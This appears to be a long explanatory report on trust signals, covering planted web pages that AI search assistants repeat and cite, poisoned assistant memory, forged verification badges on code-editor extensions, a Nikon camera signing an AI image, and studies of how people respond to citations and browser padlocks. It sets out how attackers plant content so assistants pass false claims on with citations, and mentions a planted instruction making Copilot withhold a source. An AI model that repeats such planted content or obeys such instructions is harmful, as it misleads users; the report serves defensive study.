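Two teams tested deliberately planted pages in October 2026. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, topics with little or no reliable material on the web. They invented 56 harmless topics, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page on each topic, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics.

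The planted page showed up in 31% of answers. In 28.6% the assistant repeated the content and linked to the page, in 1.0% it repeated the content without a link, and in 1.4% it gave only the link. Successful attacks therefore usually produced an accurate citation to the attacker's page. Only 26.8% of the answers that repeated the planted content warned about it, so about 22% of all answers contained false content with no warning.

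How often a page appeared depended heavily on the age of its site and whether the site had been reported to Google. The researchers put 20 pages on a site more than six years old, and 21 on new sites that they reported to Google by hand. Those 41 pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. The other 15 were on new sites left for search engines to discover, and the two percentages together imply that these hardly ever appeared. The low rate for unreported sites offers some protection, but an attacker can get past it by filling in a form to report a site to Google. A sceptical tone in the question had no large effect, much as in the test with fact-checkers and believers.

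Guerra and colleagues also compared pages that ChatGPT had retrieved and cited with pages it had passed over. The odds of a citation were 1.7 times as high for pages that used technical terms correctly and 1.2 times as high for pages that included references. Pages that named an author or organization were no more likely to be cited. These are correlations, but neither feature gives honest publishers an advantage, since a forger can have a language model add technical terms and references in seconds.

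In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search services and tested 22 publishing sites connected with the cited addresses. On 15 of the sites, a new user could open an account and post with little or moderate effort. The team then published posts about an invented concept, and eight of the ten services cited the posts within a week. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In a comparison on other invented topics, a self-hosted blog was still uncited after a week, even with 40 posts.

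An attacker can pay someone else to plant the pages. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the service had published 13 posts on five public sites, and within an hour one AI search service had cited one of them. This single purchase shows that such a marketing service can work, but not how often it does.

Both teams invented their subjects, so their planted pages had no competition. A planted page about a common illness would compete with pages from hospitals and government agencies, and the rates would probably be much lower.

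### Why two sources may count as one

Four of the five assertions in a source list are true for Stoner's championship. The pages existed, the assistants retrieved them, and the pages supported the answer. The answer must also have come from those pages, directly or through a copy, because nobody had claimed the title anywhere else. The fifth assertion, authority, is false because the author knew of no such championship and wanted to deceive. Recommendation poisoning may also weaken the assertion of derivation, because the cited page supplies the facts but the saved instruction determines the choice.

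Readers often try to make up for a source's doubtful authority by counting how many sources agree. One participant in the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted an answer to come with "three different places, three different sources", while others were content with one credible source. Counting helps only if the sources learned of the claim independently.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an honest website has a 50% chance of reporting it if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding the claim on one such site then makes it ten times as likely to be true as false.

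| What the reader finds | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One honest site | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Two honest sites that checked separately | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| Two honest sites, one copying the other | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Two pages by someone who would publish the claim either way | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A site that copies another repeats its claim whether or not the claim is true, so the copy adds no evidence. Someone who wants to plant a claim will also publish it whether or not it is true, so none of the planted pages is evidence for it, whether there is one or thirteen. If an assistant had cited one of the $14 posts from each site, the reader would have seen five sites in agreement and no sign that one customer had paid for all the posts.

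The way assistants search can make this worse. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the assistants often search several times and take words for the next query from the results of the last one. If an attacker's first page contains an invented name, the assistant may search for that name to find more evidence and find only other pages by the same attacker.

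Software could catch some of these cases. Stoner suggests flagging a recent Wikipedia paragraph if its only reference is a website registered around the same time, which would have caught his own planted paragraph. Similar wording across sources also suggests a common origin, but an attacker can have a language model reword each copy. Neither check would have caught the hot-dog article, which was a single page on a real journalist's existing site.

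### Can't the reader judge the source?

Showing a source at least lets the reader judge it, which is a good defense of citations in the case of 6nimmt.com. In the Hacker News discussion, one user who looked at the site found it suspicious and asked why a website would exist for just one post. Another objected that anybody who searched Google for the champion would have found the same pages and had no reason to doubt them. Who is right depends largely on which link the reader opens. A reader who opened the Wikipedia article would have seen an ordinary-looking page about a real game, and would have reached 6nimmt.com only by also following the footnote.

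Teachers of media literacy recommend lateral reading instead of judging a page by its appearance, which the forger also controls. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes lateral reading as leaving a page to look for independent evidence. In a data void, that search may find only the planted pages. The reader then has to notice what is missing. Stoner's press release described players from more than twenty countries, and a tournament of that size should have produced photographs, other winners and some local news.

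Guerra and colleagues argue that an ordinary search results page full of obscure blogs and forums is a warning to users, and that this warning disappears when an assistant turns the same results into a confident paragraph. Noticing a planted page also depends largely on whether users open the sources.

The citation also helps readers who don't check it, because someone who notices a false source can report it, and its removal protects everyone who asks later. Wikipedia's false paragraph was gone minutes after people learned of it. A poisoned memory, however, has to be found separately in each user's account, and users who see a normal-looking source list have no reason to search for it.

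## Verified badges and signed labels attached to the wrong thing

Some trust signals come from outside the model, such as a "verified" mark beside a software publisher's name or a signed record of how a photo was made. Planted text can't produce a genuine mark, although a model can type an imitation. But a genuine mark still misleads if the software checks one thing and puts the mark beside another. Researchers showed this in 2025 with several code editors, and a photographer showed something similar with a Nikon camera.

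### A blue check mark on altered code

Extensions that add features to a code editor can also run commands on the programmer's computer, so Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor, shows a blue check mark beside extensions from verified publishers. The mark means that the publisher has passed a series of checks by Microsoft's staff (Microsoft, 2025).

In May and June 2025, the security company OX Security examined how the editor determines when to show this mark. The editor sends the extension's identifier to the Marketplace, Microsoft's online store for extensions. For one of Microsoft's own extensions, the Marketplace returned a record with the publisher's name, its web domain and the word "verified". For an identifier that didn't exist, it returned an empty list.

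The extension's files contain the identifier, and anyone can edit them. OX researchers Nir Zadok and Moshe Siman Tov Bustan (named in The Hacker News, 2025) built an extension with the identifying values of a verified one and added a command that opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. The editor looked up the copied identifier, received the genuine record and displayed the check mark beside the altered code, along with the original's download count and user ratings. With small changes, the method also worked on Visual Studio, JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA and Cursor, an AI editor based on Visual Studio Code.

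Microsoft had verified that publisher, so the Marketplace's record was correct. But the editor looked up only a name and never compared the installed files with the ones the publisher had released.

An attacker couldn't put the altered extension in the Marketplace under the publisher's name, and would have to persuade programmers to install it from somewhere else, such as GitHub. All three vendors' replies to OX leaned on how the extension gets installed:

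- Microsoft called the behaviour "by design" and rated its severity as low or moderate. It said that signature checks, now on by default, would prevent such changes. OX found that the attack still worked on June 29.
- JetBrains replied that installing a plugin by hand is a deliberate act, and that its editor warns the user about untrusted code.
- Cursor replied that it doesn't verify extension signatures, and that Visual Studio Code verifies them only at installation.

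Microsoft's reply and OX's test are compatible if the signature check doesn't stop a package installed from a loose file, but neither company explains the discrepancy. JetBrains has a good point that the warning appears while the user can still cancel, but it doesn't explain why the editor then displays a verified mark on a plugin that JetBrains classes as unverified. A colleague who later looks through the installed extensions will see the mark without having seen the warning.

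Cursor's reply reveals a second gap, which is that a check at installation can't detect later changes to the files. An attacker who can change them usually already has a program running on the computer, so changing them mainly helps the attacker hide.

### How a Content Credential works

Content Credentials are signed records that connect a label to a specific file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Each record, called a manifest, contains statements about the file, called assertions, such as which camera took a picture, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved.

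Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. Four things then allow a newspaper to check the record:

1. The camera computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and puts it in the manifest. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible.
2. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to create a new one.
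3. A certificate links the public key to its holder. A company called a certificate authority issues it, and the validator, the software that checks the picture, compares the issuer with a list of trusted ones.
4. If somebody steals or misuses the private key, its signatures still pass the mathematical test. The authority therefore has to revoke the certificate, and the validator has to find out that it did.

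If a forger edits the picture to raise the water level, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. Replacing the hash in the manifest breaks the signature, and signing the manifest again requires a key with a trusted certificate.

C2PA lets manufacturers exclude parts of a file from the hash, for instance so that a photographer can remove the location later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They could also replace the time stamp that shows when the camera signed a picture, because the signed data doesn't refer to it.

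Even a complete and valid record can contain a false statement. C2PA says that validation tests whether the record is well-formed, unaltered and from a trusted signer, not whether it is true. But it also describes the badge users see as a sign that a file is "authentic and intact". C2PA defines authenticity as freedom from tampering, but a newspaper reader could easily take an "authentic" flood picture to mean that the flood happened.

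### How a Nikon camera signed an AI image

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organizations and creators. Nikon (2025) said the feature would let users prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera.

A week later, the photographer Adam Horshack described a way around it in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera can blend several exposures into one picture, and the user can choose a file on the memory card as the first. The camera accepted any raw file (unprocessed sensor data) in the Z6III's format, even one from another camera.

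Horshack used a second Z6III, which had no certificate, to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack". He then moved the memory card to the certified camera, which he had set to combine two exposures by keeping the brighter one at each point. He selected the photo as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. Because the second exposure was black, the certified camera saved a copy of the other camera's photo and added its own signature.

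He then wrote a program that converts any digital image into Nikon's raw format. He used it to get the camera to sign a picture, generated by Google's Gemini, of a pug flying an airliner, as he describes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The signed picture was almost monochrome because he hadn't finished the colour conversion.

The statement about where the picture came from was false, but Horshack hadn't broken the cryptography, so the hash still matched the picture and the certificate was genuine. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes the same limit for signing software, which can attest only to the data it receives if it runs on a device that its maker can't fully trust.

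Nikon had anticipated part of this problem. It said in its announcement that the camera adds no record to pictures edited in the camera, and it could have treated a blend with an imported file the same way. C2PA also lets the signer of a composite list each source picture as an "ingredient". If the camera had listed the pug picture as an ingredient with no credentials of its own, a validator could have shown that most of the image came from a file of unknown origin.

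A simpler trick is to point a certified camera at a screen, which works even if the signing software has no flaw. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks for this by testing whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat image.

### Withdrawing the certificates

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. About two weeks later, it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer proved anything. The signature doesn't show whether the camera captured a picture or blended it from an imported file, so honest photographers' real pictures lost their credentials along with the forged ones.

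PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that owners whose cameras already had a certificate could keep signing pictures after the suspension if they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's online service. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, an unconnected camera still shows a revoked certificate as valid.

Validators should still have rejected these pictures because of the revocation, but the available ones didn't check for it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, a free validator, to turn the check on for everyone.

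To protect privacy, the C2PA standard makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. It permits only one method, asking an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal that somebody is looking at a picture signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues want the check to be mandatory, and suggest that validators download a list of all revoked certificates instead, so that nobody learns which one a reader is checking. The standard currently forbids such lists.

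Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation itself to November 2025, reported in April 2026 that Adobe's validator still showed the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither displayed the revocation, although both are on C2PA's list of conforming products.

Nikon's service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in the October firmware, which don't include a fix for the service.

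### Checking the displayed item at the time of display

Both cases support the rule that software must compute a badge from the exact item it displays, when it displays it. Under that rule, a code editor would hash the installed files, compare the result with what the publisher signed, and remove the check mark if they differed. A photo viewer would hash the file on the screen and check whether the certificate was still valid. Copilot's sensitivity labels also break this rule, because they describe a cited file but appear beside an answer that may have come from elsewhere.

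Following the rule takes some computation and sometimes a network connection. An editor can cache the result until a file changes, and a viewer without a connection can show the date of its last successful check instead of a plain "valid".

The rule limits how long a forgery keeps its badge after someone discovers it. It would not have exposed the pug picture as a forgery on the first day, when the signature matched the file and nobody had revoked the certificate. To prevent the forgery, the camera should have checked where the picture came from before signing it.

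### How Gemini and OpenAI show the results

As of 2026, Google and OpenAI both offer checks that start from the user's own copy of a file. In the Gemini app, the user uploads an image, video or audio file and asks, for instance, whether AI generated it. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini then looks for Content Credentials and for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's models embed in the content. If the file has credentials, Gemini summarizes its origin and edits and names the signer in a line such as "Info by Google LLC". In May, Google announced similar checks for Search and Chrome (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*).

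OpenAI adds a credential and a watermark to supported images from ChatGPT, and has offered a public web page for checking them since May (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Its developer service grades the credential as trusted, valid, invalid or not present, and reports the watermark separately.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
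|---|---|---|
| Valid credential, trusted signer | This signer made these statements about this file | Whether the statements are true |
| Valid credential, no mention of AI | The signer didn't declare any AI | Whether the signer left it out |
| Invalid credential | The file or record changed, or the validator can't read it | Whether anyone meant to deceive |
| Watermark found | That company's AI made or edited at least part of the content | Whether the content is accurate or in its proper context |
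| Nothing found | This copy has no signal that the tool recognizes | Whether AI made it, and whether anyone removed a label |

OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that the company's tool reports a credential as "detected" only if OpenAI issued it and it records AI generation. A picture signed by a Nikon camera would therefore come back as "not detected", even if it was Horshack's AI-generated pug, and a developer could easily misread that result as "not AI".

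A signer can also leave AI use out of a C2PA record, because the standard doesn't require anyone to declare it. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues put an invisible watermark in 500 AI-generated images, then signed them with records that mentioned only an edit. The records passed the signature check, while the watermark still identified the images as AI-generated. A program that compared the record with the watermark classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped ones.

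The test conditions were favourable because the researchers had embedded the watermark themselves and knew which code to look for, and nobody tried to remove it. They had also signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, which a validator with a list of trusted issuers should not trust. Still, comparing the results takes little work once a tool has run both checks. OpenAI's service runs both on images, but OpenAI tells developers to read each result independently, so they have to notice a contradiction themselves. The pug image came from Gemini and may have had a SynthID watermark when Horshack started, but he doesn't say whether one survived the conversion.

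### What a missing label means

Genuine pictures often lose their credentials. Taking a screenshot removes them, and changing the format or uploading the picture to a website can too. Google Cloud warns that any change made with software that doesn't support C2PA counts as tampering and makes validation fail, so cropping a photo can have the same result as falsifying it. Credentials can also expire. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

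On whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and advises against assuming anything from a missing credential alone. A missing badge of any kind is a useful warning only if honest items nearly always carry one. If 1% of pictures are forged and only 2% of the honest ones have a credential, a missing credential raises the probability of forgery from 1% to just 1.02%, even if no forgery has one.

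A missing watermark does not prove that a picture was created and edited without AI. Google says on its help page that heavy alterations can make a SynthID watermark undetectable and that small edits may never receive one. It therefore goes too far when it tells users on the same page that Google's AI did not create or edit a picture if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark. OpenAI's tool gives no conclusion when it finds nothing.

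Gemini also detects only the watermarks of Google's own AI, although OpenAI now uses SynthID too. A screenshot of a ChatGPT image loses the credential, so Gemini may find nothing, while OpenAI's page may still detect the watermark. For now, checking for both companies' watermarks requires using both Gemini and OpenAI's page.

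## How people respond to citations and browser padlocks

A forged citation deceives only people who rely on it, and people have to notice that a citation is missing before its absence can warn them. Several research teams have measured how people react to citations in AI answers. The evidence from web browsers goes back further. Browser makers displayed padlocks and company names for years before deciding that these signs did not work.

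### Bracketed numbers and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant typed ten questions on any subject, read ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Their software found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so even the relevant citations were not the answer's sources. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the software instead picked addresses at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and participants saw the address only when they moved the mouse over it.

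| Citations shown | Mean trust (1–10) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, roughly a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Five citations raised it no more than one did. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that a citation added 0.39 points, but that the increase was 0.27 points smaller if the citation was random. By that estimate, a random citation still raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citation. They conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but they don't report a test of this difference. The standard errors on the 0.39 and 0.27 estimates are both about 0.09, so the remaining 0.13 points could be due to chance.

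The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, and somebody who rates one answer generously will probably rate others generously too. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice as large. The benefit of having a citation would then barely remain significant, and the penalty for a random citation would no longer be significant.

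Another reason to doubt the penalty is that participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers. In the other 90%, they had no way to tell a random citation from a relevant one, so the citation's quality can't have affected their rating of that answer. Some may have remembered a bad reference from an earlier question, but Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust after people had checked one. The groups may have differed by chance.

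A larger experiment gives better evidence that people trust answers with bad references as much as answers with good ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed Google's AI answers on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccination, to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Adding references raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, invented or had broken links. The increase was greater among people with less education.

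An attacker may not gain much by forging a citation, though, because people in Ding's experiment already rated uncited answers 7.7 out of 10. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that a missing source can make an answer more credible. In Ding's experiment it made answers slightly less credible on average, but not by enough to make many people distrust them. The participants asked general questions, so they might react differently to an uncited claim about their own company's sales.

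### Does checking cause distrust?

Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, and they tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. In the statistical model, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.058 fewer checks. The size of the other coefficients suggests that a "check" here is a single mouse movement over a citation, although the paper describes a yes-or-no measure. Ding and colleagues summarize the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked the citations, which sounds as if checking lowered trust, but the model shows only that the two were associated.

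The experiment by Ding and colleagues can't show that checking citations lowers trust, because the researchers assigned the citations at random but let participants decide whether to check them. Someone who asks about their home town and reads that it lies on the wrong river will probably check the source because they already doubt the answer, and then give it a low rating. Ding and colleagues predicted that doubt would lead to checking, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checking could also lower trust directly when the cited address turns out to be irrelevant.

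In Li and Aral's study, by contrast, people who trusted AI search more also clicked more, but spent less time evaluating the results. People can click out of interest as well as suspicion. Clicking also takes more effort than checking did in Ding's experiment, where hovering over a citation showed its address but not the page. In that experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of those checks may have been accidental, since the mouse is more likely to cross five numbers than one.

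In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park report a 2025 pilot that tested the effect of checking sources. They began some quiz answers with "I'm not sure" to make people check more often. With the phrase, people opened the source for 70% of answers, up from 30% without it. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers if it matched the subject and 16% if it was unrelated. Half the answers were correct with either kind of source, so participants probably rejected many correct answers because the source was unrelated.

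The pilot had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Combined, they imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted almost every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, even though the two look the same until opened.

Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting lowered trust whether it marked text with high or low model confidence. A developer who adds such highlighting to expose weak claims may therefore also make users doubt the strong ones.

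### How often people open sources

In ordinary use, people seem to check even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (August 2026) analysed the browsing data of a panel of Google users, with result pages collected in April 2025. When a page had an AI Overview, Google's AI answer above the search results, people clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without an AI Overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and someone who only wants a film's release date has little reason to open anything.

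Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy only somewhat increases how much they check its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, without mentioning references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for reliable rates, but they had a reason to check that most users don't have.

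Longer source lists are also harder to check thoroughly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. The Overviews that cited any sources cited 8.5 on average, compared with the maximum of five that Ding and colleagues used.

Low click rates help an attacker most when few people see the false answer. If each reader has a 1% chance of opening the source and noticing the problem, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with ten readers and over 99% with 500. Forged bank details may reach one person in an accounts department, whereas a planted web page can reach thousands. Even so, Stoner's invented championship stayed on Wikipedia for more than a year, so the real chance per reader is sometimes much lower than 1%.

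### Missing signs at a bank's login page

Research on browsers shows more clearly how people respond when a sign is missing. Browsers used to display a padlock when a site used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the site. Some banks also displayed a picture the customer had chosen on their login pages, and told customers not to enter a password if it was missing.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up details such as the date of their last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and 39 played the role of an invented customer. Before one login, software on the laptop removed the padlock and the "https". Before the next, it replaced the customer's picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. At the last login, it showed a full-page warning against continuing.

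| What participants saw | Entered the password | Using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Maintenance notice instead of the picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

(The totals shrink because Schechter and colleagues left out people whose behaviour they could not confirm.)

The maintenance notice is the part of the experiment most relevant to AI assistants, because it gave an innocent reason for the missing sign. Only two people refused to log in, even though the notice misspelled "maintenance". Eve's instruction to Copilot not to cite her file for privacy reasons could serve a similar purpose if Copilot passed the excuse on to Bob.

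The warning page was much more effective, but everyone saw the pages in the same order, so some participants may already have been suspicious when they reached it. The sample was also mostly university students. One participant ignored the warning and entered the password after seeing the correct picture, so a reassuring sign can also lead someone to disregard a warning.

### Company names and imitation windows

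A padlock doesn't identify the company behind a site, so certificate authorities began selling Extended Validation certificates, which they issue after checking that a registered business owns the site. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for these sites and displayed more details about the company.

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues had 27 people classify 12 sites as real or fake. One group saw a green address bar on the real sites and read about it in the browser's help file, a second saw it without an explanation, and a third never saw it. The green bar did not significantly help people recognize fake sites. Nobody in the second group reported using the colour.

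The help file led its readers to accept more sites as real, including fake ones. It described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers expected a warning on every fake site. When none appeared, they took that as a good sign and ignored the missing green bar.

Some of the fakes were web pages containing a picture of a whole browser window, with a convincing address bar and a padlock that opened false details when clicked. Participants accepted 63% of these imitation windows. Only three people rejected all of them, two of whom became suspicious because a feature of the imitation didn't work. Whether the imitation's colours matched those of the computer's real windows made no difference. People had trouble seeing the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards, which suggests that designs may fail if they rely on users to spot a copied panel by its appearance.

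Active warnings were more effective here too. Without a warning, imitation sites whose address differed from the real one by a few pixels, such as two v's in place of a w, fooled people 48% of the time. Similar sites that triggered a yellow warning fooled them 11% of the time. People probably do worse in real life than all these figures suggest, because the researchers had told participants to look for fakes.

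The study had 27 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of the green bar. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), all of whom worked at Google, report a far larger test in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the company name from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browser installations.

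People who weren't shown the company name submitted forms at almost the same rate as those who were (43.49%, against 43.45%). They also accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details about as often (55.9% and 55.5%), and they didn't leave pages sooner. The one clear difference was that they opened the site details panel less often (on 0.02% of page visits, against 0.25%), perhaps because the name had drawn accidental clicks. Thompson and colleagues also examined 20 popular sites separately, and one had significantly fewer visits.

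The experiment removed the name from genuine sites, where nothing else looked wrong. This resembles an attack that uses a near-perfect copy of a site, but it doesn't show whether a missing name would help someone who had already noticed an odd address. Thompson and colleagues partly addressed this question with surveys of login pages. In one, they displayed the wrong country code beside the company's name, such as Russia's for a British bank. This had no significant effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group mentioned it.

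### Why Chrome gave up both signs

Chrome 77, released in September 2019, moved the company name from the address bar to the panel that opens when users click the padlock. The Chrome Security UX team explained that the name did not appear to lead people to make safer choices. It also took up space and could confuse users, since the registered company is often not the brand they know. The finance site Mint, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc." The team acknowledged that no single study was conclusive and based its decision on the research as a whole.

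The name could also mislead users without any forgery. Hofmann (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, announced a similar change for Firefox and pointed out that someone could get a certificate with another company's name by registering a business under that name in a different jurisdiction. Even if the certificate authority checked the business correctly, users would see a name they trusted on a stranger's site.

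Users did notice the padlock, but they read too much into it. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. When the picture included a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% when a neutral settings icon replaced it and 50% when there was no icon. Only 11% thought the padlock meant only that the connection was secure. Many of the others believed that it was safe to enter data on the site or that the site respected their privacy. In another survey, published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63% of 463 people thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning.

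That misunderstanding became more dangerous as HTTPS spread. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites supported it. By 2023, according to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites. The padlock still correctly indicated that the connection was encrypted, but honest and dishonest sites now displayed it about equally often. In version 117, planned for September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with the settings icon and continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure.

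The survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues suggests that shops should have lost many customers after this change. The Chromium Blog gives no figures for purchases, but it reports that in an earlier trial of the new icon, users opened the site's settings more often and did not express confusion. A survey that asks people to judge a shop makes them look for a padlock that they would otherwise ignore. The citation experiments may have drawn attention to citations in the same way, since Ding's participants and Li and Aral's were also asked to rate answers.

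### From connections to claims

Developers of chat interfaces can learn most from the browser studies about missing signs. If almost nobody reacts when a padlock or company name disappears, few people will notice when a citation disappears from an answer. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings over small positive signs, and the results for both kinds of warning support that recommendation.

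That advice is much harder to follow for citations, because a browser can check an encrypted connection by itself, but checking a claim requires reading its source.

| | Padlock | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The connection to the site | The sentence beside it |
| What software can check reliably | The whole statement | Whether the source exists and whether the application retrieved it |
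| What remains for the user | Judging whether the site is honest | Judging whether the source supports the sentence and deserves trust |
| What users lose without it | Very little | The quickest way to check the answer |

Chrome could retire the padlock because nearly all connections had become secure, which left few exceptions to warn about. Citations are not nearly that reliable. Seo and colleagues found so many sentences that misrepresented the cited page that warning about each one would constantly interrupt users, who would learn to ignore the warnings. It would be more practical to start with a narrower warning, such as one for account numbers missing from the cited file.

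LLM applications should keep their citations, even though Chrome removed the padlock, because the few people who open them can report errors. A better lesson from the padlock is to describe citations more precisely, since users will probably read a plain number as proof that somebody checked the answer. An application that has only retrieved its references could label them "pages found". Users may well not understand the difference, since Google redesigned the padlock in 2016 to make it clearer and 89% of people in the later survey still misread it.

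The results for imitation windows apply almost unchanged to false notices in chat answers. A developer can reserve part of the screen for real notices, but the experiment with mismatched colours suggests that users will miss a fake outside that area unless the difference is very obvious.

The low rates of checking may not apply to important decisions. In the bank experiment, 63% of the people playing a role continued past the full-page warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. The participants in the citation studies had little to lose if an answer was wrong, so an accountant about to pay a large invoice may open the source more often than they did. But when the only warning sign in the bank experiment was a missing picture, 92% of the people using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

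## Source lists built by the application instead of the model

Few users open cited sources, so an application that leaves all the checking to them will let many false references through. The application can catch some of these itself, because it has a record of which documents it retrieved and what they contain. The number it can catch depends largely on how much of each reference the model writes.

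### Typed references, markers and pointers

In the simplest design, the model writes the whole reference. When asked about the warehouse lease, it might write "Lease Agreement, clause 14" and a web address, and the application displays both like any other text. Models often get such references wrong. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 331,809 academic references written by models and found that 50.29% were invalid. A manual check of 400 of the rejected references confirmed that 392 were invalid.

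When the model writes a citation marker, as in Copilot in 2024, the application looks up the title and link, so an invented file can't get a working reference. But the reader still has to find the relevant passage, which may be one line in a forty-page lease.

A pointer citation also gives a position in the document. The application quotes the text at that position in its stored copy, so the model chooses the passage but can't change its wording.

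Assistants with web search already cite mostly pages they have retrieved. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, at most about 5% of the cited URLs were missing from the search results. The researchers classed 1–2% of cited URLs as invented, but some of those had come from the search results, so the test probably mislabelled a few real pages.

### What the vendors' interfaces return

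Anthropic's Citations feature uses pointers. According to Anthropic's documentation, its software splits each document into sentences before the model reads it. The model outputs citations in an internal format, which the software converts into a document number, a position and the text at that position. In one example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the model answers that the sky is blue. The citation contains positions 20 to 36 and a copy of the second sentence.

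Anthropic says the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply. This rules out invented sources, but the model still chooses which passage to cite and may choose one that doesn't support the claim. The documentation therefore goes too far when it says that citations return "the exact passages that support each claim", since the software ensures only that the passages are exact. Some claims may also get no citation, and Anthropic warns that a prompt demanding only structured data can produce few citations or none.

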